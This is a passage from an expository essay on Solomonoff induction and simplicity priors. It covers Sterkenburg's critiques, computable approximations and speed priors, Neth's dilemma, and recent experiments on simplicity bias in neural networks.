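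A defender of simplicity can take this as vindication. Someone who wants to do almost as well as every usable set of weights, without favouring any of them, ends up favouring positions with short programs, even without intending to. On this view, Occam's razor follows from being open-minded, so we don't have to assume it. This is a real result that the argument from shrinking weights can't provide. It also gives the defender an answer to the tautology, because K uses a fixed language.

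The critic can accept all this and still say that simplicity follows from dominance here and explains nothing further. The constant factor also leaves a lot of freedom in choosing the weights. Reversing the first billion weights, or the first 2^10,000, doesn't affect optimality in this sense, because changing finitely many weights changes each by at most some constant factor.

Sterkenburg objects more sharply that whether a universal prior's weights are optimal depends on how someone writes the prior down. He proved that every universal prior equals both a mixture with computable weights, which can't be optimal, and a mixture with weights that dominate all others, as the weights 2^(−K) do. He therefore calls the optimality that Hutter claims "meaningless".

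The second half of his proof explains why poor weights do less harm than they seem to. If the hypotheses on Levin's list have weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the millionth hypothesis's own weight gives a regret bound of a million bits. But the list also includes, say in position 500, the mixture whose own weights are 2^(−K). That mixture has a weight of 2^(−500), and the millionth hypothesis has a weight of about 2^(−30) within it. The millionth hypothesis therefore has a total weight of at least about 2^(−530), which lowers its regret bound to about 530 bits.

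The same reasoning applies to shuffling the weights. If someone scrambles the weights over Levin's list in a way that no program could reproduce, the universal prior is still on the list with some positive weight w. The scrambled mixture's loss on any sequence is therefore at most −log₂ w bits greater than the universal prior's. So over this class, bad weights add at most a constant to the loss, and a million-bit bound for one hypothesis may greatly overstate the loss.

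That protection exists because Levin's class, unusually, contains good mixtures of its own members. In the three-hypothesis example, cutting the weight of "all 1s" to 2^(−1000) increased the loss by nearly 1,000 bits, because neither of the other hypotheses could take its place. Even over Levin's class, w is not guaranteed to be large. If the scramble puts the good mixture in a position with a weight of 2^(−1,000,000), the bound on the extra loss relative to that mixture is a million bits.

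### A thousand observations

These constants matter when data is limited. As with the 300 patients, a regret bound with more bits than there are observations guarantees nothing. Including a hypothesis with a weight of 2^(−5000) in the mixture doesn't help someone with a thousand observations, and dominance doesn't determine which hypotheses get the larger weights. Defenders of simplicity can fairly say that convergence in the limit can't explain any success people have actually observed. Something about the weights must explain it, and a preference for simplicity is the obvious candidate.

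Sterkenburg agrees that limit results give no guidance about the short term, but he thinks this weakens the defenders' case at least as much, because the theorems support all universal priors equally. To prefer one prior for a particular thousand observations, a defender has to argue that its machine gives short programs to the patterns likely to occur there. In his view, that is an ordinary argument for a particular inductive bias, an assumption that favours some patterns over others, and no longer an argument from universal induction. He thinks the general advice amounts to little more than including as many hypotheses as possible, and he asks whether that required so much mathematics.

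The defenders' best answer is that preferring simple theories has worked in practice, with simplicity measured in languages that scientists chose for other reasons. *Against Occam's Razor* insists that this is an empirical claim, and one could test it by giving two forecasters different priors and the same limited time to predict the weather. If the forecaster who preferred simple models did better, the paper argues, simplicity itself probably wouldn't be the reason. Simple models are usually easier to work with, so someone who prefers them can try more models and find a good one sooner. On this account, we should prefer whatever is easiest to use, even if it is a complex model for which good mathematical tools already exist.

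A commenter objects that this confuses the probability that a model is true with the usefulness of adopting it. People still use Newton's theory of gravity, though it is known to be wrong, because it is accurate enough and much more convenient. The distinction is sound, but if scientists kept simple theories partly because they were convenient, the success of those theories is weaker evidence that simple hypotheses are more often true.

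Solomonoff eventually conceded, in effect, much of the critics' case about short runs. According to Sterkenburg, he long regarded the dependence on a machine as "a serious flaw in the concept" and looked for an objective machine. In his later writings he treated the choice of machine as a way to give the predictor prior knowledge. A meteorologist could choose a machine on which the laws of fluid motion have short programs, and its prior might do well within a thousand observations. The representation theorem makes this exact, because choosing a machine is the same as choosing weights. If the meteorologist's prior succeeds quickly, much of its success comes from what meteorologists had already learned about the weather.

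## 2015–2023: What computable approximations lose

The meteorologist can choose a machine but can't run the resulting predictor, because no program can calculate what a universal prior predicts. Anyone who wants to use such a prior has to settle for a computable approximation. Putnam's proof applies to every such approximation, so each one converges only for a limited class of sources, and two people who choose different ones may never agree.

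### Why predictions are harder to approximate than the prior

An algorithm can approximate a universal prior M from below by running all programs in parallel and adding 2^(−L) whenever an L-bit program finishes printing the data. But the predicted probability of a 1 after the data x is the ratio M(x1)/M(x), and the algorithm has only lower bounds on both numbers. If those bounds are 1/8 for M(x1) and 1/4 for M(x), the estimate is 1/2. If the algorithm then finds more programs that print x followed by a 0, the bound on M(x) might rise to 1/2, and the estimate would fall to 1/4.

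Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, proved that no other method of calculation avoids this problem. Their proof uses a sequence in which every second bit repeats the one before, but M's probabilities for the repetitions do not converge to 1. They define a rival that uses M's prediction for the first bit of each pair and gives the repetition probability 1. If a program could approximate M's predictions from below, it could approximate the rival's too, so M would dominate the rival. But the ratio of M's probability for the sequence to the rival's is the product of M's probabilities for the repetitions. Infinitely many of these are below some fixed number less than 1, so the product goes to zero, which contradicts dominance.

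Sterkenburg gives a shorter proof. Assume that a program can produce rising lower bounds on the predictor's probability of a 1 after any data. We can then build a sequence as follows:

1. Run the program in parallel on the sequences 1, 11, 111 and so on, until the lower bound for one of them passes one half. This must happen eventually, because "all 1s" is computable and the predictor converges on it.
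2. Add a 0 to that sequence. The predictor gave this 0 a probability below one half.
3. Add 1s after the 0 until the lower bound again passes one half. This must happen too, because the opening followed by endless 1s is also a computable sequence.
4. Add another 0, and repeat the last two steps forever.

A program can carry out these steps, so the sequence is computable. But the predictor gives each of the sequence's infinitely many 0s a probability below one half, so it doesn't converge on the sequence, which contradicts the convergence theorem. Putnam's construction requires finding the less probable bit at every step, which can't be done from lower bounds. Sterkenburg's only requires waiting until a lower bound exceeds one half, and it then stays above one half because the bound never decreases.

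### Having to predict now

M's predictions are still computable in the limit, which means a program can produce an endless series of estimates that converges to the right value. But the estimates can move in either direction, and nobody can tell how close the latest one is. Leike and Hutter think a theoretical ideal must be at least this computable to be useful, because one can then stop the program at any time and get a preliminary answer. One version of the universal prior discards every program that prints only finitely many bits, so that no probability is lost. For some universal machines, this version is not computable even in the limit, because it depends on which programs print forever.

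Suppose someone predicts the next bit by searching for programs that reproduce the data so far. After a minute, the programs found that continue with a 1 have a total weight of 4 units, and those that continue with a 0 have a weight of 1, so the estimated probability of a 1 is 80%. An hour later, a shorter but slower program with a weight of 16 prints a 0, and the estimate drops to 19%. The next day, an even shorter and slower program with a weight of 64 prints a 1, and the estimate returns to 80%. The predictor cannot tell from these figures whether the estimate will reverse again.

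The forecaster therefore needs a rule for when to stop. If the rule is computable, such as "stop after 2^n steps when predicting the nth bit", the search and the rule together form a computable predictor, which fails on some computable sequence. If the rule isn't computable, nobody can follow it. Sterkenburg concludes that a predictor isn't a usable method just because it can be approximated. Counting every predictor that is computable in the limit as a method doesn't help either, because a version of Putnam's proof shows that no predictor in that larger class is optimal for the whole class.

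### Caps on time and length

The usual approximations limit programs' running time, length, or both. Researchers who train neural networks to imitate the universal prior also use such limits. A time limit removes the obstacle to listing the computable hypotheses. Suppose each program has n² steps to print the nth bit, and we treat any program that misses a deadline as printing 0s from then on. Every program then produces a definite infinite sequence, so we can list these sequences, give them positive weights and calculate the mixture's predictions.

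The mixture's regret against a sequence with weight 2^(−50) is at most 50 bits by dominance, just as for the uncapped prior. But the mixture fails on the sequence that Putnam's construction builds against it. Although that sequence is computable, every program for it must miss a deadline, since otherwise the mixture would contain the sequence and learn it.

Limiting program length leaves only finitely many programs. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) uses a fixed program length because running every program for every length of time is impractical. There are about two million programs of up to 20 bits, so a predictor with that limit can learn at most about two million patterns, however much data it receives.

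### Schmidhuber's speed prior

In 2002 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a prior without a fixed deadline, in which slower programs get less weight. In a lecture for a general audience, Serious Science's *Speed Prior*, he objects that Solomonoff's prior can give high probability to data that are extremely hard to compute. He notes that a computer generates most of its files within microseconds and that very few take days. He therefore requires data that take more than t steps to compute to have a total probability of at most about 1/t.

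The speed prior runs programs in phases. In phase i, every program of L ≤ i bits gets 2^(i − L) steps, so each extra bit halves a program's time. Filan, Hutter and Leike showed in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (2016) that, up to a constant factor, an L-bit program that needs t steps to print the data contributes 2^(−2L)/t. This counts the program's length twice. They proposed a modified speed prior in which the contribution is 2^(−L)/t, so doubling the running time halves the contribution, as does adding one bit. A 50-bit program that takes a thousand steps then contributes about as much as a 40-bit program that takes a million.

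Suppose a 50-bit program prints the first n bits of a sequence in n² steps. This program alone contributes 2^(−50)/n² to the probability that the modified prior gives those bits, so the predictor's total log loss is at most 50 + 2 log₂ n. Fewer than 90 of the first million bits, and fewer than 110 of the first billion, can therefore receive a probability of one half or less. With the uncapped prior, the limit would be 50 for a sequence of any length.

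This is a weaker form of dominance, in which the fraction shrinks as the data grow instead of staying fixed. The guarantee is useful only if the fraction shrinks slowly. Filan and colleagues point out that the fair-coin distribution gives every sequence of n bits at least 2^(−n) times the probability that any hypothesis gives it, yet it never learns. In the modified speed prior, the fraction shrinks only as fast as one over a power of n, so the average excess loss per bit goes to zero, but the bound no longer rules out occasional bad predictions that continue forever.

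The guarantee covers every source whose probabilities a program can calculate, up to a constant factor, in polynomial time, which means in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of n. For Schmidhuber's original prior, Filan and colleagues could prove a similar guarantee only for sources without randomness. A program that prints the results of 1,000 coin tosses needs about 1,000 bits of input, and the original prior counts them twice. The proof therefore allows an extra loss of about 1,000 bits on 1,000 tosses, which is too large for it to guarantee anything about learning.

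| Predictor | Sources it provably learns | Time to calculate its probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Universal prior | All computable sources | No program can |
| Modified speed prior | Sources computable in polynomial time | At most doubly exponential |
| Schmidhuber's speed prior | Deterministic sequences computable in polynomial time | At most exponential |
| Vovk's predictor (1989) | Sources within limits on time and program length fixed in advance | Polynomial |

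These times make the speed priors impractical in the worst case. The method Filan and colleagues analyse for Schmidhuber's prior might need around 200 phases for 100 bits of data, which is more than 10^62 steps. They also proved that neither speed prior is computable in polynomial time. If one were, Putnam's construction would run in polynomial time and produce a sequence that the predictor gets wrong at every step, contradicting the guarantee that limits its errors to a number proportional to log n. Like the universal prior, each speed prior learns every sequence in a certain class and must therefore lie outside that class itself.

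Vovk's predictor runs in polynomial time, so the sequence on which it fails can also be computed in polynomial time, but with a higher power of n than the limit allows. The speed priors don't require choosing the power in advance, but they take much longer to compute.

A preference for fast programs is also a substantial assumption about the world. Schmidhuber infers from his prior that the universe will not become many times older than it is now, that large-scale quantum computing will not work well, and that apparently random events such as beta decay come from a hidden deterministic program. His 2000 report, *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, gives the universe at most an even chance of lasting beyond what the current phase can compute. Someone who rejects these forecasts has a reason to reject the prior.

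### Neth's dilemma

A defender of Solomonoff's prior can answer the objection about machines by appealing to convergence, and the objection about computability by appealing to approximations. The philosopher Sven Neth argues that nobody can use both answers together. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, which appeared in a journal in 2023, reasons as follows:

1. The prior depends on an arbitrary choice of universal machine. Defenders reply that this doesn't matter in the long run, because the predictions of all universal priors converge with probability 1 if the source is computable.
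2. No program can calculate the prior. Defenders reply that people can use a computable approximation.
3. Every computable probability measure gives some computable sequence probability zero, by Putnam's argument.
4. Two approximations may give probability zero to different sequences. The merging theorem then doesn't apply to them, so nothing guarantees that they will converge with each other.

Someone who relies on convergence therefore has to recommend a predictor that nobody can run, because with approximations there is no promise that the choice of machine will stop mattering.

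A pair of small machines shows how this can happen. On both, the code 00 selects the fair coin and 01 selects "all 1s". The code 10 selects "alternating 1010..." on machine A and "pairs 11001100..." on machine B. After the code 11, both machines run any program for a standard universal machine. Both are therefore universal, and their full priors converge with each other on all these patterns. Now suppose we ignore codes longer than two bits and rescale the remaining weights to 1/3 each. If the data are 101010..., the two predictors give the correct next bit these probabilities:

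| Bits seen | Capped predictor A | Capped predictor B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.833 | 0.833 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.971 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.9995 | 0.5 |

After two bits, B has only the coin hypothesis left, so it can never learn the pattern. A and B disagree even more about longer stretches of future bits. After ten bits, A gives a probability of almost 1 to the next 20 bits alternating, while B gives this a probability of about one in a million. Neth cites a 2018 theorem by Nielsen and Stewart that generalises this. If one predictor gives positive probability to an event that another gives probability zero, the first must also give positive probability to the two moving towards maximal disagreement. Here A gives that outcome a probability of 1/3 before seeing any data.

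A cap that rises as data arrive would fix the problem with this pair, because B would eventually include "alternating". But a similar pair exists for any computable predictor P, including one with a rising cap. Let D be the computable sequence that Putnam's construction builds against P, and let Q be a mixture with half its weight on P and half on D. Q is computable and includes everything that P does. On D, however, P never assigns the correct next bit a probability above 1/2, while the probability Q assigns it approaches 1.

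A defender could accept only approximations that agree about which events have probability zero. Neth replies that these approximations would all rule out the same computable sequences in advance, although Solomonoff's prior was meant to avoid assumptions beyond computability. The modified speed prior, for example, learns every source computable in polynomial time, whichever ordinary universal machine we choose. Two people with different machines will therefore nearly always make similar predictions about such a source in the long run, but this is guaranteed only for sources in that class.

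Another way out is to say that the universal prior represents an agent's real probabilities and the approximation is just a tool for calculating them. Neth grants that this would escape the dilemma but doubts that a physical being or a human-built machine could have an incomputable prior, because everything such an agent does could equally come from a computable prior.

If two computable mixtures both include the true source, dominance makes them both converge to it, so the dilemma doesn't show that approximations usually disagree. Two mixtures can keep disagreeing only if at least one excludes the true source, but their users can't tell from the theory whether that is the case.

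### The universal prior as an ideal

Solomonoff accepted that his prior was incomputable and called it a "gold standard" for induction. People often use ideals they can't reach. A theory of perfect rationality, for example, may guide people with limited time and memory. Approximations to the universal prior can also be improved, because for any fixed machine and data, raising the limits on time and program length eventually brings the estimates as close to the ideal prediction as we like.

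However, this convergence holds when the data stay fixed and the limits rise. The prior was attractive for a different kind of convergence, in which predictions become good as the data grow. With the limit at two bits, B gives the next bit of 101010... even odds no matter how much data it receives. Raising the limit after a million bits will improve B's next prediction.

Sterkenburg also objects that the ideal excludes no computable predictor. For example, a predictor might give the next bit a 90% probability of being 1, whatever the earlier bits were. We can build a universal machine that runs this predictor if the input starts with 0, and runs other programs only after a 1 followed by a thousand 0s. If we ignore codes longer than 1,000 bits, only this predictor remains in the machine's prior, so it counts as an approximation to the ideal. We therefore can't infer how well a method predicts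 from the fact that it approximates Solomonoff's prior.

The obvious answer is to fix a sensible machine first, but the convergence theorem gives no reason to prefer one. Once the machine is fixed, a defender can say that a predictor with higher limits is closer to its prior and that the stubborn predictor is a poor approximation. Even then, every approximation to that prior lacks the guarantee that was supposed to make the ideal worth approximating.

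### What the limits do to each explanation

Coverage still explains why a computable mixture learns, but the class is narrower than "everything computable", and someone has to choose it. A forecaster who uses the n² deadline assumes that the true source meets it. If the forecasts succeed, coverage doesn't explain why the source met the deadline.

The argument from convergence to Occam's razor fails for any simplicity prior that people can run, because no such prior converges on every computable sequence. But the choice of which descriptions are short becomes more important, because a cap can turn a small weight, which would only delay learning, into a weight of zero. Suppose the shortest code for "alternating" on the full version of machine B has 50 bits. B's uncapped predictor then loses at most 50 bits on 101010..., while the capped one loses a bit at every step after the second.

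A limit on program length uses simplicity to decide what a predictor can learn at all, which simplicity didn't do in Solomonoff's theorem. A time limit could decide this instead by selecting fast programs, as could an arbitrary list of long programs. Defending the length limit requires showing either that the sources people actually meet tend to have short programs in the chosen language, or that short programs are so much easier to search that starting with them is worthwhile even without that tendency.

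## 2019–2026: Experiments on simplicity bias in neural networks

Whether the patterns people encounter tend to be simple is partly an empirical question. Researchers can study it with neural networks by changing how strongly a network favours simple functions without changing which functions it can represent. In experiments published in 2025, networks with a weaker preference for simplicity made significantly more errors on simple patterns after seeing half of the possible cases. The prior weights of hypotheses therefore matter when data are limited, even if all of them are positive. But the experiments don't show that one notion of simplicity suits every problem, and they give little support to Solomonoff's prior.

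### A prior that learns only what it has seen

A rule that diagnoses a disease from seven symptoms, each present or absent, answers true or false for each of the 2^7 = 128 combinations. There are 2^128 such rules, or about 3 × 10^38. A uniform prior gives each rule a weight of 2^(−128), so it excludes none of them.

If we know the correct answers for 64 of the 128 combinations, 2^64 rules agree with all of them. For any unseen combination, these rules form pairs that differ only in their answer to it, so exactly half answer "true" and the uniform prior gives even odds. The odds are still even after 127 combinations, when two rules remain and they disagree about the last one.

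This predictor loses one bit on each new combination and 128 bits in total, exactly the regret bound for a weight of 2^(−128). It has full coverage and converges, making no errors once it has seen every combination, but it predicts unseen combinations no better than a coin toss.

The same pairing proves a no-free-lunch theorem. The two rules in a pair produce the same training data, so any learner makes the same guess for both, and that guess is right for one and wrong for the other. Averaged over all 2^128 rules, every learner gets half of the unseen cases right. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) proves a general version with a similar counting argument. A simplicity prior can therefore beat chance on some rules only by doing worse than chance on others, and whether it helps overall depends on which rules occur.

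### Random parameters as a prior

A neural network calculates its output from its input using many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training changes the parameters until the outputs fit a set of examples. Modern networks often have many more parameters than examples and can fit even random labels, yet they often do well on new cases. Guarantees that depend on a small class of rules don't easily explain this success on new cases.

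Before training, researchers set a neural network's parameters at random. Many settings compute the same function, and some functions correspond to far more settings than others. The probability that random parameters produce a given function can serve as a prior over functions. Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis studied this prior in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018), which became a conference paper in 2019.

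In experiments on networks that compute true-or-false functions, the highest probability a function could have fell exponentially as its estimated complexity rose. The underlying theory describes what form such a bias would take if networks had one, but doesn't prove that they do. Researchers also couldn't change the bias much, so the networks' success might have been due to some other property.

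### Weakening the bias

In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) varied the strength of the simplicity bias in a small network with ten layers of 40 units, each applying an S-shaped function called tanh. They drew the network's random parameters from a bell curve centred on zero. With a standard deviation of 1, the network strongly favours simple functions. Raising the standard deviation to 8 weakens this preference.

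To estimate the prior, researchers drew 100 million random sets of neural network parameters and recorded which function of seven binary inputs each set computed. A function's share of the draws estimates its prior probability. Direct counts can cover only the most probable functions, because 100 million is a tiny fraction of the 2^128 possible functions.

The network can represent all 2^128 functions, whichever standard deviation the researchers use. The experiment therefore changes the probabilities that the prior assigns to functions without changing which functions it covers, much like the thought experiment of shuffling a universal prior's weights.

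Mingard and colleagues wrote each function as a string of 128 bits, listing its answers in a fixed order. They scored the string's complexity with a measure based on Lempel–Ziv compression, which saves space by referring back to stretches that have already appeared. A string with few repeated stretches gets a high score. "Always false" gets a low score because its string is 128 zeros. A function that just returns its last input also gets a low score, because its string alternates between 0 and 1.

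They then chose a target function, trained networks on its answers to 64 of the 128 inputs until the networks got all 64 right, and tested them on the other 64. They repeated this from 1,000 random starting points, and also tested an unbiased learner that picks at random from all the functions that fit the training answers.

| Learner | Errors on simple targets | Errors on very complex targets |
|---|---|---|
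| Network with a strong bias (standard deviation 1) | Lowest | High |
| Network with a weaker bias (standard deviation 8) | Significantly higher | High |
| Unbiased learner | No better than chance | No better than chance |

The strongly biased network usually learned functions simpler than the target, while the other network usually learned more complex ones. Both fitted the training examples perfectly, so the examples alone can't explain the difference.

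### How strong the preference has to be

Mingard and colleagues estimate that even with a standard deviation of 8, the network's simplest functions are about 10^25 times as probable as the average function. This bias towards simplicity is still too small to offset the large number of complex functions.

Each extra bit of complexity roughly doubles the number of functions. If it also halves the probability of each function, every level of complexity gets about the same total probability. Mingard and colleagues found nearly this pattern at a standard deviation of 1. If the probability falls more slowly, complex functions get more of the total probability because there are more of them. For example, if each extra bit divides a function's probability by 1.87 (2^0.9) instead of 2, the functions with a complexity of 120 bits are together about a thousand times as probable as those with a complexity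 of 20 bits.

A general preference for simplicity is therefore not enough for good predictions from limited data. The network that did well had a prior close to 2^(−K), with K estimated by compression. This resembles the weights in Solomonoff's prior, but the cancellation doesn't depend on what "complexity" measures. It would also occur with an arbitrary ranking of the functions, provided that each level had twice as many functions as the one before. A learner with that prior would do well on whichever functions came first in that ranking.

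Another test limited the complexity of the functions a learner could choose. The unbiased learner did best when the limit equalled the target's complexity, and its errors rose steadily as the limit was raised further. This agrees with the guarantees for learning from limited data, which weaken as the number of candidate rules grows. The strongly biased network's errors barely changed as the limit rose above the target's complexity. Its weights had much the same effect as a well-chosen limit, without anyone needing to know the target's complexity in advance.

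### Training and images

These results would matter less for priors if training, rather than the initial distribution, determined which functions the networks found. To check this, Mingard and colleagues used Bayes' rule to predict the outcome of training. They multiplied the prior probability of each level of complexity by the chance that the best functions at that level would fit all the training examples. For example, a function that is wrong on 10% of inputs has about a 0.1% chance of fitting 64 random examples. The predictions closely matched the complexity of the functions that trained networks found, for both standard deviations and several training set sizes.

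Mingard and colleagues also trained larger networks on 1,000 images of handwritten digits and on 5,000 small colour photographs. In both cases, the networks made more errors when the distribution of the parameters was wider. When the researchers made the target more complex by mislabelling some of the digits, the advantage of the strongly biased networks shrank, as it had for complex functions of seven inputs. These experiments used a different complexity measure, which estimates how densely the boundaries between a network's answers are packed among the images.

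Widening the distribution changes the complexity of the functions, but it also pushes the network into what researchers call a chaotic regime, in which each layer amplifies small differences between inputs. Similar inputs can then get unrelated answers, so knowing one answer reveals little about its neighbours. These functions are less smooth as well as harder to compress. The experiments show that changing the prior changes the errors on unseen cases, but they leave some doubt about whether compressibility or smoothness is responsible.

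### Lempel–Ziv and Solomonoff

Mingard and colleagues are cautious about the connection with Solomonoff's theory. In an earlier version of the work, *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), they wrote that finding out whether such connections are "superficial or profound" would take much more research. In the 2025 version, they call the subject an interesting direction to explore.

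Sterkenburg doubts that it will lead anywhere. He accepts that the match between the networks' prior and real data may be significant. But in his view, a preference that matches one popular compression method is a particular inductive bias, and he sees little use, or even meaning, in treating it as a stand-in for "the" universal simplicity prior. He thinks that identifying a network's bias is only a starting point, and that the next step is to ask which kinds of data that bias suits.

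The compressed length that Lempel–Ziv methods give can also differ from Kolmogorov complexity. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) points out that LZW, a relative of the method Mingard and colleagues used, doesn't search through programs or weight them by length. For instance, a short program can print the first million binary digits of π, but a Lempel–Ziv compressor can barely shorten them.

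The gap is wider still for strings of only 128 bits. As Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge, a universal prior can have any distribution over sequences of a given finite length, with a suitable choice of machine. Machine B, from the example of the 300 patients, gives every 128-bit string a probability of 2^(−129) from its copying program, and everything else on the machine adds at most 2^(−1000). B's prior is universal, but on this task it would be almost exactly uniform and would predict the unseen half of the inputs at chance. The strongly biased network's success can't be evidence for universal priors in general, because one of them would fail the same test.

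A defender can answer that nobody would choose machine B, and that Mingard and colleagues report similar results with other measures of complexity. Those results make it less likely that the findings are an artefact of Lempel–Ziv compression, and suggest that several everyday measures of simplicity agree with one another and with the networks on small problems. Extending this to Solomonoff's prior still requires an argument for a particular universal machine.

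### Training networks on random programs

Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) tried to build the connection deliberately. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, they trained networks to predict the output of random programs. A network that minimises its average log loss on such data behaves like a mixture over the programs, with each program weighted by how often it was drawn, so choosing the training data is a way of choosing the prior.

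They first tested whether networks can learn to imitate a mixture. They used random sources in which the probability of the next bit depends on a varying number of earlier bits, because a known algorithm calculates the exact mixture for these sources. On sequences of 256 bits, a large Transformer (the type of network behind most large language models) matched the exact mixture. On sequences of 1,024 bits, Transformers failed. LSTMs, an older type of network that carries a memory from one symbol to the next, did best.

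The main experiment used programs generated in a small language with seven instructions. Each program could run for up to 1,000 steps, use up to 200 memory cells and print up to 256 symbols. Training took 500,000 rounds of 128 sequences, or 64 million sequences in total. Larger networks predicted the programs' output better, but all networks did worse on the output of longer programs.

A network could do well at this simply because its test data came from the same source as its training data. Testing whether the training helps with other tasks is more informative. Grau-Moya and colleagues tried the networks on 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings, and the Transformers' accuracy increased slightly. The researchers say they can't guarantee that the networks have anything like Solomonoff's universality, and note that random programs don't necessarily favour the tasks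 that people care about.

They therefore want to change how often different programs appear. In their programming language, drawing programs differently increased the share of interesting ones by a factor of 137. They proved that the resulting prior remains universal under mild conditions, a result similar to Sterkenburg's theorem about biased coins. Convergence in the ideal case barely limits these frequencies, so the researchers can choose the ones that make training useful.

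### Small weights in an imperfect network

Real networks only approximate the mixture that ideal training would produce. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) shows that for a source of weight w, the exact mixture's error bound is ln(1/w), but the extra error from an approximation can grow in proportion to 1/w.

Suppose a predictor's average log loss over the whole training distribution may exceed the mixture's by 0.01 bits. The predictor could copy the mixture everywhere except after one opening that the mixture gives a probability of 2^(−20), where it gives even odds for the next 10,485 bits. This adds at most 0.01 bits to its average loss, because the opening almost never occurs in training. But if the true source is a fixed sequence that begins with this opening, each of those predictions adds 1/2 to the squared error, for a total of over 5,200. An exact mixture that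 gives the source a weight of 2^(−20) would have a total of at most 14.

When Li and Teng average over sources by weight, the damage is small again. A network can therefore do very well on typical data and very badly on a rare kind of problem. They propose generating more training data for rare but important problems to raise those problems' weight. This result is a theorem about what can happen, not a measurement of real networks, but it weakens the argument from coverage for any trained predictor, because a tiny positive weight no longer guarantees a tolerable loss.

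*Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) describes an ideal learner that starts with a prior over many possible distributions of programs and learns which distribution produced its data. This learner is as incomputable as Solomonoff's, so it may offer no more practical guidance.

### Are real problems simple?

In 2024 Micah Goldblum and colleagues argued for a general simplicity bias in a position paper on no-free-lunch theorems and Kolmogorov complexity. The theorems give equal weight to all functions, almost all of which are incompressible. If the functions people want to learn are mostly compressible, an average over all functions is a poor guide to how learners will perform, and a single preference for simplicity could help in many subjects.

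The results on digits and photographs fit this picture, but past successes are hard to turn into a justification. Ebtekar and colleagues show that the no-free-lunch argument also applies to learning from earlier problems. They imagine an infinite population of creatures, each born with a fixed function that maps each of 19 numbers to one of the same 19. All possible functions are equally common. Each day brings a new number, and a creature survives only if its function returns that number unchanged. After three days, all the survivors have given three correct answers, but only one in 19 will survive the fourth day. Selection can't produce a tendency to generalise unless some functions were more common to begin with.

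Ebtekar and colleagues propose favouring accessible hypotheses, meaning those with short descriptions given everything the predictor already knows. For example, specifying the text of *Hamlet* takes many pages for someone who has never come across it, but only the title for someone who knows where to find a copy. They prove that another predictor can beat theirs only to the extent that its code contains additional information about the data. They also think there is preliminary evidence that leading AI systems roughly approximate such a predictor.

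This means giving up the search for an absolute notion of simplicity. Two people who know different things will have different priors, and both priors will count as favouring accessible hypotheses. The idea resembles Solomonoff's later advice to choose a machine that reflects what one already knows. It doesn't answer the critics' main objection, because the theory doesn't supply that knowledge.

A preference for simple rules can work well on one set of data and still mislead outside it. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* proposes distrusting simple solutions to problems that have long gone unsolved. Suppose nearly all the cows in a set of photographs stand on grass. "Green background" is a simpler rule than anything about the shape of a cow, and it does well on other photographs from the same collection, but it fails for a cow on a beach. The paper uses a deliberately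 small network to detect such shortcuts, since whatever a very small network can learn is probably simple. Such failures don't conflict with the experiments on seven inputs, because there the same target function supplied both the training and the test cases.

Mingard and colleagues warn that too strong a simplicity bias would make complex functions hard to find, though they couldn't make their networks' bias much stronger than it already was. Their results address why large networks generalise at all, which they treat as a separate question from what makes one good network better than another. On the second question, they think much of the progress in models such as GPT-4 probably comes from biases other than simplicity that arise during training.
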